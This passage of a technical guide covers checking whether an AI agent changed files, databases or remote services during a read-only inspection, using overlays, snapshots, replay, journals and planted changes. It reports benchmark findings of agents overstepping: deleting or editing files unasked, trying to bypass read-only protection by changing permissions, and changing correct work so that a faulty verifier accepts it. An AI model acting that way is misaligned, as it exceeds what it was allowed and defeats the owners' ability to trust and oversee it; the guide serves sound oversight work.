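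This makes an overlay better than two manifests at showing transient changes to existing files. A manifest comparison would show only that `tax.py` is missing, while the overlay also leaves a copy of `config.yaml` for the owner to ask about. The overlay shows less about files that the agent creates and then deletes. If the agent had added `payments/test.txt` and then removed it, the upper directory would contain at most an empty `payments/` directory.

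Two other operations leave confusing entries:

- **Renaming a directory.** By default, the overlay refuses to rename a directory from the lower layer, and `mv` responds by copying everything in it. Renaming the shop's `images/` directory would produce 200 new files and a whiteout.
- **Changing permissions.** With an option called `metacopy`, the kernel copies up only a file's details when its permissions or owner change. The file in the upper directory then has no data, and someone who reads it there directly may think the agent emptied it.

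To avoid both mistakes, the owner can use the upper directory as a list of places to look, then compare the files themselves in `/snap/shop` and `/ov/merged`.

### Container diffs

Docker also uses overlays for its containers because, as jvns.ca's *how containers work overlayfs* (2019) explains, copying an 800-megabyte image for each new container would be slow and waste disk space. According to Docker's *OverlayFS storage driver*, the image is the lower directory and the container's own layer is the upper one. If the owner builds an image that includes the shop's files, every change the agent makes to them goes into the container's layer.

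The command `docker diff` then lists the changes since Docker created the container. It marks each path `A` for added, `D` for deleted or `C` for changed. The sample listing in Docker's reference, for a container running the web server nginx, has 19 lines. Eight are additions, such as log files and temporary directories, and the other 11 include device files like `/dev/console`. These changes happened without an agent, so the owner should do a control run in a second container.

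A `C` doesn't show what changed. Depending on how Docker stores the layers, it can also appear next to a file that the kernel copied up but nobody altered. The owner has to compare the file with the one in the image.

The listing also leaves out *volumes*, which are directories that Docker mounts into the container from elsewhere. Docker's *Storage drivers* treats them as separate from the container's layer. Suppose the owner reuses the earlier command, which mounted the shop's directory at `/work`, but forgets the `ro` that made it read-only. The agent would edit the original files directly, and `docker diff` would show none of the changes. That command also included `--rm`, which deletes the container and its layer on exit, so the owner would have nothing left to list.

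### Routes from the copy to the original

A copy can contain links to original files. If `config.yaml` is a symbolic link to `/srv/settings/config.yaml`, the overlay contains a copy of the link but not of the file it points to. Unless the container hides `/srv/settings`, an edit through the link changes the original file.

Credentials are a more serious problem. The copied `config.yaml` has the same payment key as the original, so the payment company can't tell whether a request came from the copy or the real shop. An agent in a perfect copy of the shop could still change the real payment account. The owner should replace each key in the copy with one for a test account, or block all network access except the connection to the model.

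*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) copies a whole desktop session for an agent, including the running programs. Connections between programs on the same machine carry over to the copy, but TClone closes every connection to an outside server, because the server couldn't treat both sessions as the same client. The copy has to reconnect, and the owner can require approval before it does. Huang and colleagues state that TClone can't undo external effects such as sent emails and payments.

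TClone can also withhold files and credentials from the copy. It records which resources an application uses when a person operates the application, and allows the agent only those resources. The recordings are incomplete because agents also use tools, such as Python scripts, that a person at the desktop may not need. The agent may therefore fail in the copy at something that would have worked on the original.

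### The cost of making copies

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a filesystem for agents that try several solutions at once and keep one. Each attempt gets a *branch*, which works like an overlay. BranchFS copies a file when the agent first modifies it and uses markers to record deletions. The agent program then either *commits* the branch, which applies its changes to the original, or *aborts* it to discard them.

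Creating a branch took 292 microseconds for a directory with 100 files and 310 for one with 10,000, so the size of the original hardly matters. The other two operations depend on how much the agent changed:

| Data changed | Commit | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 317 µs | 315 µs |
| 100 KB | 514 µs | 365 µs |
| 1 MB | 2,100 µs | 890 µs |

These are medians of ten trials on one machine, and Wang and Zheng call the evaluation preliminary. BranchFS reads a large file at 19% of normal speed in its ordinary mode and 82% in a faster mode. Unlike the overlay, it makes the original read-only while a branch exists, so nobody can change the lower layer by accident. The shop's live server couldn't save orders during that time, which is another reason to start from a snapshot.

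The owner should always end an inspection with an abort, after saving the list of changes. But BranchFS also accepts commands through a control file inside the filesystem, so the owner should test whether the agent can reach that file and commit its changes to the original. BranchFS also has the gap with absolute symbolic links described above, and its abort doesn't undo anything sent over the network.

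Taking a new copy after every action would show which action made each change, but each copy adds a layer, which slows reads of unmodified files. Huang and colleagues found that ordinary overlays took about 1.3 milliseconds to read a 1-megabyte file from a lower layer with no added layers, and 5.7 milliseconds with 50. Files the agent had already written took about 1.4 milliseconds to read, however many layers there were. After 50 actions, a command that reads 1,000 unmodified files of that size would therefore take about 5.7 seconds instead of 1.3. Most inspections need only one layer, which adds too little delay to notice.

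### Undoing changes to remote services

A copy of the agent's files doesn't include a remote database. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that returns the agent's machine and the database to an earlier point together. It saves the machine's running processes and a snapshot of its filesystem. It also places a proxy between the agent and the database and prepares a *compensating action* for each write, which is an operation that reverses the write.

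Suppose the agent marks order 2 as refunded. The proxy turns this into three steps within one transaction:

1. It saves the row for order 2 as it stands.
2. It makes the agent's change.
3. It records the keys of the rows that the change affected.

To roll back, the proxy applies the compensating actions from last to first, which restores order 2's old values. It rejects any request it can't reverse.

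When Guo and colleagues tested this on 50 database tasks, it added 3% to the completion time. On nine system administration tasks without a remote service, the overhead was 1%. The working version of the proxy supports only SQL databases, so the shop's payment account would need its own proxy.

Planarian's rollback can recover from changes, but it can't show that the agent made none. If the agent refunds order 2 at 10:02 and the owner rolls back at 10:10, the real database will have had the wrong status for eight minutes, and another program could have emailed the customer in that time. The system also relies on nobody else changing the data the agent can see. In a live shop, a customer might change the delivery address of order 2 at 10:05, and restoring the saved row could erase the new address.

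Some database services, including Neon and Dolt, can branch the database itself. A branch is better for an inspection because the agent's writes never reach the real tables, and Planarian can use one where available. Where only compensation is possible, Planarian doesn't let a second copy of the agent's machine use the proxy, because the two copies could interfere with each other's data.

### Rehearsing changes on a database clone

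A planning agent can test a proposed change on a *clone*, a separate copy of the database. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) reports tests of this approach on PostgreSQL systems with a main server and a replica, under load from other queries. The author, Nikolay Samokhvalov, is the founder and chief executive of PostgresAI. The company has an interest in the result because it advertises, in *Zero drama Postgres*, a service that rehearses changes on a full copy of a customer's data.

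Samokhvalov proposes three separate roles. An AI analyst drafts a change and has no write access to the live database. An ordinary program runs the change on a clone, and a second AI model reviews the measurements. Only the program can write to the live database, and only after approval.

When models acted alone in the benchmark, they caused 13 measured harms. Samokhvalov then put their changes through the three-role process, which blocked 12 of the 13 harmful ones and approved 377 of the other 378. Those 378 were "safe or unclassified", so some of the approvals may have been mistakes. He describes the test as retrospective and in-sample, meaning it used changes already known from the benchmark. With only 13 harmful changes, the result is consistent with a true blocking rate as low as 64%, even if the cases were independent.

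The failures are more useful for an inspection, because they show how a clone can mislead:

| What differs on the clone | What the rehearsal shows | What happens on the live system |
|---|---|---|
| A table has 128 rows instead of 5.1 terabytes of data | Dropping it takes milliseconds | The replica can stop applying changes for a while |
| There are no idle connections instead of thousands | A function that creates temporary tables runs well | Connections delay each other |
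| The check covers only the main server | An index looks unused | Queries on the replica need the index |

A plan based on the copy would be wrong in each of these cases, even though the agent had changed nothing on the live system. The owner should therefore list the known differences between the copy and the live system next to the plan. The live system may also have changed since the owner made the copy, so the owner should compare the files and tables the plan mentions on both systems before anyone carries it out.

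### Three kinds of replay

If the agent has already worked on the original, the owner can still use a copy to investigate. People use the word "replay" for at least three procedures, which support different conclusions:

| Procedure | What runs again | If the copy changes | If the copy stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model again | The model, and whatever commands it now chooses | The agent can make this change when given this request | The new run changed nothing |
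| Re-executing the commands | The recorded commands, without the model | The commands can make this change | The original run changed nothing, provided that the commands met the same conditions |
| Reapplying a journal | Neither the model nor the commands, only the recorded changes | The journal contains changes | The journal contains no lasting change |

Asking the model again gives the least evidence about the original run. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may run different commands in response to the same request. New runs only sample what the agent tends to do. If 30 of them all leave the copy unchanged, the agent could still make a change in up to 9.5% of runs, at the 95% confidence level. Even if the owner knew the rate was 1%, they couldn't tell from that whether the original run made a change.

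A model's output varies between runs, but re-executing the recorded commands removes that source of variation. For this reason, Guo and colleagues had a model work through the tasks once in several of their tests, then repeated the recorded tool calls on each system they wanted to compare. This works well for measuring speed, since every system gets the same work. To learn whether the original run changed something, the owner also needs each command to have the same effect as before.

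### A clean replay of a run that changed its target

Suppose the owner finds on Monday afternoon that the fees in `config.yaml` differ from those in Sunday's backup. Both the agent and a colleague worked in the directory that morning. According to its log, the agent ran `python tools/fees.py` at 10:15. To find out whether the agent changed the fees, the owner restores the backup to a new directory and runs the agent's commands there.

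The owner hasn't read the script, which does the following:

```
if config.yaml is less than 24 hours old:    stop
if PAYMENT_KEY is not set:                   stop
ask the payment company for its fee table
if it is newer than the saved table:         write it to config.yaml
```

In the original run, `config.yaml` dated from Friday at 09:15, so it was 73 hours old. The key was set, and the payment company sent version 8 of its fees. The saved table was version 7, so the script replaced it. Here is what could happen in the copy:

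| Run | Age of `config.yaml` | Payment key | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 hours | Set | Version 8 | File changed |
| The restored files have new modification times | A few minutes | Set | No request sent | No change |
| The owner left the key out of the copy | Over 73 hours | Missing | No request sent | No change |
| The owner used the payment company's test server | Over 73 hours | Test key | Version 7 | No change |

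Any one of these differences is enough to make the replay show no changes. The command ends without an error, every hash matches, and the owner wrongly concludes that the colleague changed the fees. Two of the differences are sensible precautions, though. With the real key, the replay could have repeated the agent's requests to the live payment account, including any that made changes.

If the script printed "saved fee table 8" on Monday morning but printed nothing in the copy, the two runs took different paths. To repeat the original path safely, the owner can restore the files with their old modification times, set a dummy key and have a small local server return the reply recorded in the proxy's log. If the script then writes version 8 to the copy, the agent's command could have made the change. If the result also matches the current file byte for byte, the agent is very likely responsible,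 unless the colleague ran the same script.

A replay can also show a change that the original run didn't make. If the backup leaves out compiled Python files, running the script in the copy may create a file that the original directory already had.

### Reapplying a journal

A *journal* records the changes themselves, so the program that reapplies them doesn't need the original commands, credentials or remote replies. In *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated world that several agents share. When agents make conflicting requests, such as moving to the same square, the simulator determines which succeed. The journal starts with the full state of the simulation and then records each change the simulator makes.

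Their replay program works like this:

1. It loads the recorded starting state.
2. For each entry, it checks the sequence number, the hash chain, and the hash of the state before the change.
3. It applies the recorded change and checks the hash of the new state.
4. It compares the result with saved copies of the full state, called checkpoints.

The replay program doesn't call the model or settle any conflicts again. In 12 scripted runs with 144 steps, the rebuilt state matched all 156 checkpoints. Chen and colleagues also damaged the journals in 1,332 ways by deleting, duplicating, swapping or altering entries, or by cutting off the end. The program rejected every damaged version when it had a separately stored record of the final state.

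Without that record, it accepted all 144 journals that ended early at a complete step. In another 12 cases, Chen and colleagues altered some of the accompanying data and recomputed the hashes, and these versions also passed the internal checks. Only a comparison with the original values stored elsewhere revealed the changes, just as an outside copy can reveal changes to a hash chain.

Chen and colleagues write that replay tests "serialization consistency, not scientific correctness." A successful replay shows that the stored entries reproduce the stored states, but not that the simulator settled the conflicts correctly or that the journal is authentic. The journal also leaves out fixed settings, separate text logs, and the internal state of the model and the random number generator, so the replay can't detect changes to them. The 12 runs were scripted and the data isn't public, so the result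 is evidence for the method in one simulator.

For a no-change check, a journal is useful mainly alongside snapshots. The owner applies the journal to the starting snapshot and compares the result with the real final state. If they differ, the recorder missed something. If they match, the journal accounts for every lasting difference, but the recorder may still have missed a temporary change, such as the 40 seconds when `config.yaml` was missing.

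PostgreSQL's write-ahead log is a more complete journal because it records every change to a permanent, logged table. If the owner has a full backup from before the run and has kept the log since then, PostgreSQL can rebuild the database on another server as it was at a chosen time. For example, if the agent changed an order at 10:02 and restored it at 10:04, a database rebuilt to 10:03 would show the changed order. The rebuilt tables don't show who made the change, so the owner still needs a log that identifies the agent.

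### When a clean replay is evidence

Re-executed commands that leave a copy unchanged support the claim about the original run only under these conditions:

- **The same starting state.** The copy matches a snapshot from just before the run, including ignored files, permissions and modification times.
- **All the actions.** The record includes every shell command, every use of a built-in tool and every background job, in the right order.
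- **The same inputs.** The commands get the same settings, clock readings and remote replies, and their credentials work in the same way. If a program uses random numbers, it gets the same ones.
- **The same software.** The programs have the same versions and run with the same permissions.
- **The same results along the way.** Each command gives the output and exit code in the original record, apart from differences that the owner listed in advance, such as a printed time.
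- **The same boundary.** The copy includes everything that the claim covers, such as the running server and its database.

The fifth condition is the easiest to check and can expose a failure of the others. It isn't enough on its own, because a script can print the same line whether or not it writes a file. If the owner has system call records from both runs, comparing the files each run opened for writing is a stricter test.

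Even when all of these conditions hold, timing can make a replay differ from the original run. If two programs write to the same file, the result may depend on which finishes first, and that can change between replays. Repeating the replay may reveal this variation, but it can't show which program finished first in the original run unless the record includes that order.

If the owner can't establish one of the conditions, the answer remains "unknown" after a replay that doesn't change the copy. A replay that does change it is still useful, because it shows the owner which command and file to look for in the original record.

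## How far a clean result can be trusted

If the web shop's owner applies these methods and finds no change, the agent may still have changed something, because every method has gaps. The likelihood depends on how often agents make changes during this kind of task, how often the check misses a change, and how often it flags a harmless run. Benchmarks give some idea of the first rate, but the owner has to measure the other two because they depend on the particular check.

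### How often agents exceed their task

*Overeager Coding Agents*, the benchmark with the two-channel recorder, measures how often agents go beyond a harmless request when there are no permission prompts. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to tidy a directory that contains scratch files and the only copy of the production passwords. An agent that deletes the passwords along with the scratch files has overstepped.

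Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of 76 scenarios, which differed only in a block of text that spelled out what the user consented to. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models:

| Model | Runs that overstepped, with the block | Without the block |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Other results in the paper weaken the table's evidence that a clear statement of limits prevents most overstepping. With a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7's overstepping rate without the block was 6.6% instead of 21.1%. In the main set of 500 scenarios, which also vary the wording, files and traps, an explicit statement lowered GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The owner should still write "change nothing" in the request, but can't rely on it.

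The rates also include some runs in which the agent changed nothing, because reading a sensitive file without authorization counts as overstepping. A program decides each case by looking for listed traps. When two people labelled 50 of the runs, the program had flagged every run that they considered overeager. But they could see the program's verdict and could read only the first 200 characters of the prompt, so their agreement is weak evidence about what the program misses.

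*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 500 runs for each of 20 combinations of agent and model. The agents overstepped in 1,951 of the 10,000 runs (19.51%), which the paper calls an elicitation rate. Users shouldn't expect the same rate, because the sampling favours the types of scenario that have already triggered overstepping. SNARE also adds pressure to the scenarios, such as a claim that a demo starts in five minutes or an invitation to clean up anything else.

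A run in SNARE counts as overstepping if it triggers one of the scenario's traps or if the agent adds or deletes a file without being asked. An edit to an existing file counts only if it triggers a trap. The paper's limitations section describes the file rule slightly differently, as a net change in the number of files. Read literally, that rule would miss an agent that deletes one file and adds another.

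The file rule can also flag changes that the user would have accepted. In at least two scenarios, the text explicitly allowed the action, but all 19 combinations tested on each still counted as overstepping.

The two benchmarks give very different results for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it overstepped in 1.1% of runs in the first benchmark and 42.8% in SNARE. It had the lowest rates of the four agents in the first benchmark and the highest average in SNARE. Qu and colleagues suggest that the file rule and the sampling explain SNARE's generally higher rates. Whether or not that is right, a published rate depends on the tasks and on what the checker counts as overstepping, as well as on the agent, so the owner can't simply look up a figure for a product.

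### The tests closest to an inspection

In those scenarios the agent has work to do, whereas in an inspection it isn't asked to change anything. The closest published test to an inspection is in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026). Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and continued it with a language model playing the user. In one version, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow.

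The models still edited, created or deleted files in many sessions:

- Kimi K3 did so in 31 of 100.
- DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15.
- GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6.

In one session, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback and whether that would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with the criticism and edited three files. In another session, the user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro whether something was feasible, and it answered by building it.

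No real file changed in these sessions, because the simulating model also wrote the tool results. The user hadn't forbidden changes, and the earlier part of each session came from ordinary coding work, so an edit may have seemed welcome. A language model judged whether each session contained a change. A person who checked ten of its verdicts disagreed with three, because those sessions had edits only to comments, Markdown or a context document, which the person didn't count as real changes. A no-change check should count them, so the judge's stricter rule suits it better.

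Lim and Neo also tested agents that needed to edit a read-only file. The models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, often by changing the file's permissions. A rule against this in the project's instructions reduced the attempts to zero for GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* has a group of tasks in which the agent has to run or test a function and report the result. It should leave existing files and the environment alone unless the task requires a change. The table shows five of the ten combinations tested:

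| Agent and model | Added an unrequested file | Changed an existing file | Changed the environment | Failed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 8.5% | 28% | 0.5% |
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 41% | 10.5% | 2.5% | 11.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 21% | 13% | 16.5% | 31.5% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 98% |

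Agno changed almost nothing, but it also failed nearly every task, so its low rates aren't evidence that it avoids unwanted changes. The 79% is hard to interpret because the testing tasks allow the agent a separate test script when it needs one. The environment column includes actions such as installing a package, and it relies on a language model's judgement, which agreed with human reviewers in 92.5% of sampled cases. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

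The paper traces many of OpenHands's violations to a file tool that both reads and writes, and keeps its write access even when the task only requires reading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding written rules to the prompt reduced OpenHands's unrequested edits across all tasks from 15.2% to 10.7% of runs, but unrequested new files rose from 6.4% to 7.2%.

Phone agents also make unrequested changes. *MOBILEGYM* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated phone that stores the data of 28 apps in a form a program can compare. After each task, it reports every difference from the starting state that the task didn't call for. Nine models left such differences in 4.7% to 14.5% of runs, and more capable models didn't always leave fewer. Some of the tasks only ask for information, but these figures don't separate them from tasks that require a change. The comparison also misses changes that the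 agent undid, as any before-and-after comparison does.

None of these figures measures how often an agent in plan mode changes a target after being told to inspect it and change nothing. The question-only sessions and the function-running tasks come closest, and both suggest that unrequested changes are common enough to justify a check. For a better estimate, the owner can run typical inspections on disposable copies and count the changes.

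### Testing the check with planted changes

To find out what a check misses, the owner can make a *planted change*, a deliberate mutation made only to see whether the check reports it. This differs from a negative test, which is used to find out whether a write can succeed at all.

The plants should cover every type of change that the check is supposed to detect:

| Type | Planted change in the web shop | What should report it | What normally won't |
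|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Replace one character in `app.py` and restore the old modification time | Content hashes | A list of sizes and modification times |
| Permissions | Make `config.yaml` readable by every user | A list of permissions | Content hashes and `git status` |
| Ignored file | Add a comment to `.env` | Content hashes, if the list includes the file | `git status` |
| Reversed change | Delete `config.yaml`, wait two seconds and restore it with `cp -p` | A record of file operations | Content hashes |
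| Database row | Change the status of a test order | Row hashes | Hashes of the source files |
| Remote call | Create a harmless label in a test account at the payment company, then delete it | A decrypting proxy or the company's audit log | Any comparison of local files |

The owner could run the test as follows:

1. Make a disposable copy of the shop and the database, and use the payment company's test account. Planted changes are real changes, so they don't belong on the live system.
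2. Have a script choose at random which sessions get a plant and which get only ordinary reading. Hide the list from the person who reads the results.
3. Make each change by a route that the agent could use, such as its editing tool, a shell command, a script or a background job.
4. Run the complete check with the real list of expected differences. A plant may go unreported because an exclusion is too wide.
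5. Count a plant as caught only if the report identifies the planted change. An alarm about another file doesn't count.
6. Restore the copy and take a new baseline before the next session.

Suppose the script plants 60 changes, ten of each type, and the check reports them all. The miss rate could still be above zero. If the check misses a fraction $p$ of such changes, the chance of 60 catches in a row is $(1-p)^{60}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

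$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%$$

The result is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%. If the check had missed one planted change, that upper bound would be about 7.7%.

The 5% bound applies to the mixture of plants as a whole. With ten plants of each type, the bound for any one type is 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 plants of that type without a miss, or 354 for all six types. A script can make that many, but repeating the same command 59 times would add little, because a check that catches one `chmod` on `config.yaml` will probably catch the next. The plants need to vary in file, route and timing, much as an agent's own changes would.

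The bound applies only to the types of change that the owner planted. If nobody planted a new scheduled job, catching 60 out of 60 planted changes is no evidence that the check would find one. After any incident or unexplained difference, the owner should add that type of change to the planted set.

The owner should also deliberately cause the check itself to fail, for example by making a file unreadable to the hashing program or stopping the second snapshot halfway. The correct result in these cases is "unknown". Qu and colleagues found that one rule raised false alarms when it ran on an empty final snapshot. A check can also make the opposite mistake and treat missing data as unchanged.

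### Faulty checks

An owner may want a language model to write the check. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models write *verifiers*, programs that decide whether an agent has completed a task correctly. It ran the verifiers for 222 tasks on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included correct solutions, ordinary errors and attempts to cheat.

Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions. They rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of incorrect ones, but much of that apparent strength came from verifiers that rejected everything. In the records Yin and colleagues analysed, such verifiers caused 87.9% to 96.0% of the rejections of correct solutions.

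In one failure directly relevant to a no-change check, a banking task allowed the agent to look up a customer's dispute history, which only reads data. The model that wrote the verifier left this query off its list of permitted tools, so the verifier rejected all nine correct solutions, labeling the query an "unrelated or unsupported mutation." The model's own tests didn't include the query, and none had shown the verifier accepting a complete correct solution before the model submitted it.

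A no-change check that always raises an alarm would catch all 60 planted changes, so the test also needs harmless sessions. These should include every kind of reading the inspection allows, such as running `git status`, querying a table and fetching a web page. If 60 varied harmless sessions raise no alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is also about 5%.

Checks written by people can be wrong too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from published benchmarks and dropped 45 because their original verifiers were defective. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. A hashing script that skips unreadable files has the same flaw.

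They also used *mutation testing*, here meaning that they deliberately broke the verifier rather than the target. They altered one part at a time and confirmed that each change altered the result of at least one test case. The owner can do the same by switching off the permissions comparison and repeating the permissions plants. If the check still reports them, another part is detecting them. If switching off a part never changes a result, either that part is redundant or no plant tests it.

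A check can also work at first and fail later, when the starting data have changed. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in reused verifiers that compare the state before and after a task. One task told the agent to assign a garden plot to someone and keep the plot's initial status. That status was "Active" when a model wrote one of the verifiers, and the verifier stored that word instead of reading the initial status on each run. When the plot later started as "Dormant", the verifier rejected an agent that correctly left it dormant and accepted one that changed it to "Active".

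Most of the verifiers still worked with new starting data. Of 96 written by DeepSeek Flash, 89 judged every main test case correctly with the original data and 83 did with the changed data. For DeepSeek Pro, the count fell from 83 to 81. But one verifier that passed all twelve of its main cases then accepted a result that left out a required file, because the relevant record was nested one level deeper than the verifier checked. The owner should therefore repeat some of the planted changes from a fresh baseline and vary their location in the target.

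The paper then reports 44 assignments in which a verifier decided when an agent's work was finished. Each assignment started from two saved points in a task. The agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of the 33 assignments where the verifier had made no errors in tests with the new starting data, but in only 1 of the 11 where it had made errors. This was an exploratory analysis of 22 groups of tasks with two related models, but it is still a good reason to test a check on the kind of data it will be used on.

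A false alarm can also lead an agent to change the target. In one task, the agent had correctly assigned some issues to the current backend team, but the verifier rejected the work. The agent was told only that the result wasn't acceptable, so it moved two issues to the old team, and the verifier accepted that. In a no-change check, an agent told that it changed something may try to undo a change it never made, so the owner should send alarms to a person and not to an agent that can still write.

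### What a clean result leaves

The rates combine by ordinary probability. Suppose the agent changes something in 5% of inspections, the check catches 90% of those changes, and it raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless runs. These are round numbers for the calculation and don't come from any of the studies. In 1,000 inspections, the results would on average be:

| | Clean result | Alarm | Total |
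|---|---|---|---|
| The agent changed something | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| The agent changed nothing | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

Of the 860 clean results, 5 are wrong, or about 0.6%. Before the check, the owner put the chance of a mutation at 5%, so a clean result makes one much less likely. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, come from a real mutation, so the owner should find out what caused the difference before blaming the agent.

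In general, if $m$ is the share of runs with a mutation, $s$ the share of those that the check catches and $f$ its false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{mutation} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s) + (1-m)(1-f)}$$

The 90% detection rate probably comes from planted changes, so it covers only the types that the owner planted. Suppose half of the agent's mutations are of a type that the check can't detect, such as reversed changes when the check only compares hashes. Of the 50 runs with a mutation, 25 are then detectable, and the check misses 2.5 of them. The other 25 look like harmless runs, so 10% of them raise an alarm by accident and 22.5 come out clean. In total, 25 of the 880 clean results are wrong, so the check has reduced the original 5% only to about 3%.

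How much this matters depends on how often the agent makes changes in the first place:

| Share of runs with a mutation | Chance of a mutation after a clean result | The same, if the check can't see half of the mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 30% | 5% | 19% |

The last row is close to Kimi K3's rate in the question-only sessions. For an agent with that rate, a clean result from a check with a large blind spot would be wrong about one time in five. Preventing writes would help more than improving the comparison, because it would reduce the share in the first column.

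The calculation can also help the owner choose a second check. Consider one that catches 90% of the kinds of mutation it can detect, has a 10% false alarm rate and makes its errors independently of the first. If both checks are unable to detect the same half of the mutations, the chance of a mutation after two clean results is 2.6%, barely below the 2.8% after one. If the second check can detect exactly the half that the first can't, the chance falls to 0.6%. A second hashing program therefore helps much less than a record of file operations. In either case, the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 19%, so the owner has more alarms to investigate.

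An "unknown" result doesn't count as clean. If the owner counted a run with a missing log as clean, $s$ would be lower than the value estimated from the planted changes.

### A model report

A report of the result should let a reader see what the check covered without having to ask. This one describes an invented inspection in which the shop's owner asked the agent to plan the upgrade of the payment library:

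| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The agent changed nothing inside the boundary during the interval, apart from the expected differences. |
| Agent | Product, version, model and settings, with automatic updates off. The owner kept a copy of the settings file. |
| Boundary | The shop's directory, including ignored files and `.git`; the home directory of the agent's account; the orders database, including permissions and sequences; the settings of the payment account. |
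| Not covered | The hosting account, for which the agent had no credential; support tickets at the payment company. |
| Interval | 09:58 to 10:45. The agent's first action was at 10:02 and its last process ended at 10:31. The owner approved the plan after the final snapshot. |
| Baseline | Snapshots from 09:58, stored where the agent couldn't write. |
| Prevention | A read-only mount for the directory and a restricted role on a database replica. Test writes failed before and after the run. The payment company offers no read-only key, so the agent's key could write. |
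| Comparison | Hashes and permissions of 9,412 paths, hashes and `xmin` values of all table rows, and two readings of the payment settings. |
| Record | File operations by every process, with no lost events; 64 network requests, all decrypted. |
| Expected differences | Session files in the agent's home directory: three found, and the owner read all three. New customer orders: 14 found, and the server's log traced each to a customer. |
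| Exclusions | Access times. |
| Test of the check | 60 planted changes of six types, all reported; 60 harmless sessions, with two false alarms. |
| Unknowns | One `POST` request to the payment company timed out at 10:17. The company provides no way to look up its result and no limit on how long updates take. |
| Verdict | Directory, home directory and database: no change found. Payment account: unknown. |

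The verdict for the whole claim is "unknown" because the claim includes the payment account, even though three parts are clean. The owner can still use the plan for the code and the database, and ask the payment company about the request before upgrading anything.

A verdict of "no change found" describes the result of the check. The owner could write the stronger "the agent changed nothing" only if the argument that the agent was prevented from making changes held for every part of the target. If the report is for someone else, the snapshots, logs and scripts should go with it so that the reader can repeat the comparison.

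### Matching the methods to the stakes

Few inspections need everything in that report. The right combination depends on what a missed change would cost and how easily the owner could reverse it:

| Stakes | Example | Prevention | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A personal project with a recent backup and no live credentials | A read-only mount or sandbox, with one test write | A manifest that includes ignored files |
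| Medium | A company's shared code and a test database | The same, plus a read-only database role and no unneeded external tools; test writes by several routes | Manifests, row hashes, and a tool-call log stored out of the agent's reach |
| High | A live payment system, customer records, or a result that an auditor will rely on | A disposable copy without real credentials; read-only accounts for anything that the agent must see on the live system | All of the above, plus records of file operations and network requests on another machine, provider audit logs, planted changes and a second person to review the result |

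When the stakes are low, the routine takes a few minutes once the owner has scripted it. A plan mode is a useful addition to the mount but does not replace it.

At medium stakes, most of the extra work is setting up a database role and a separate identity for the agent, but the owner can reuse both for every later inspection. If a difference turns up, the owner can start investigating with the tool-call log. Planted changes are worth making when the owner first sets up the check and again after a major update to the agent product.

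When the stakes are high, the agent should work mostly on a copy of the target. The owner should give it live access only to find out what it can't learn from the copy, such as a table's actual size, and withdraw that access as soon as the agent has the answer. If the result for any part that matters is "unknown", approval of the plan should wait until someone has resolved it.
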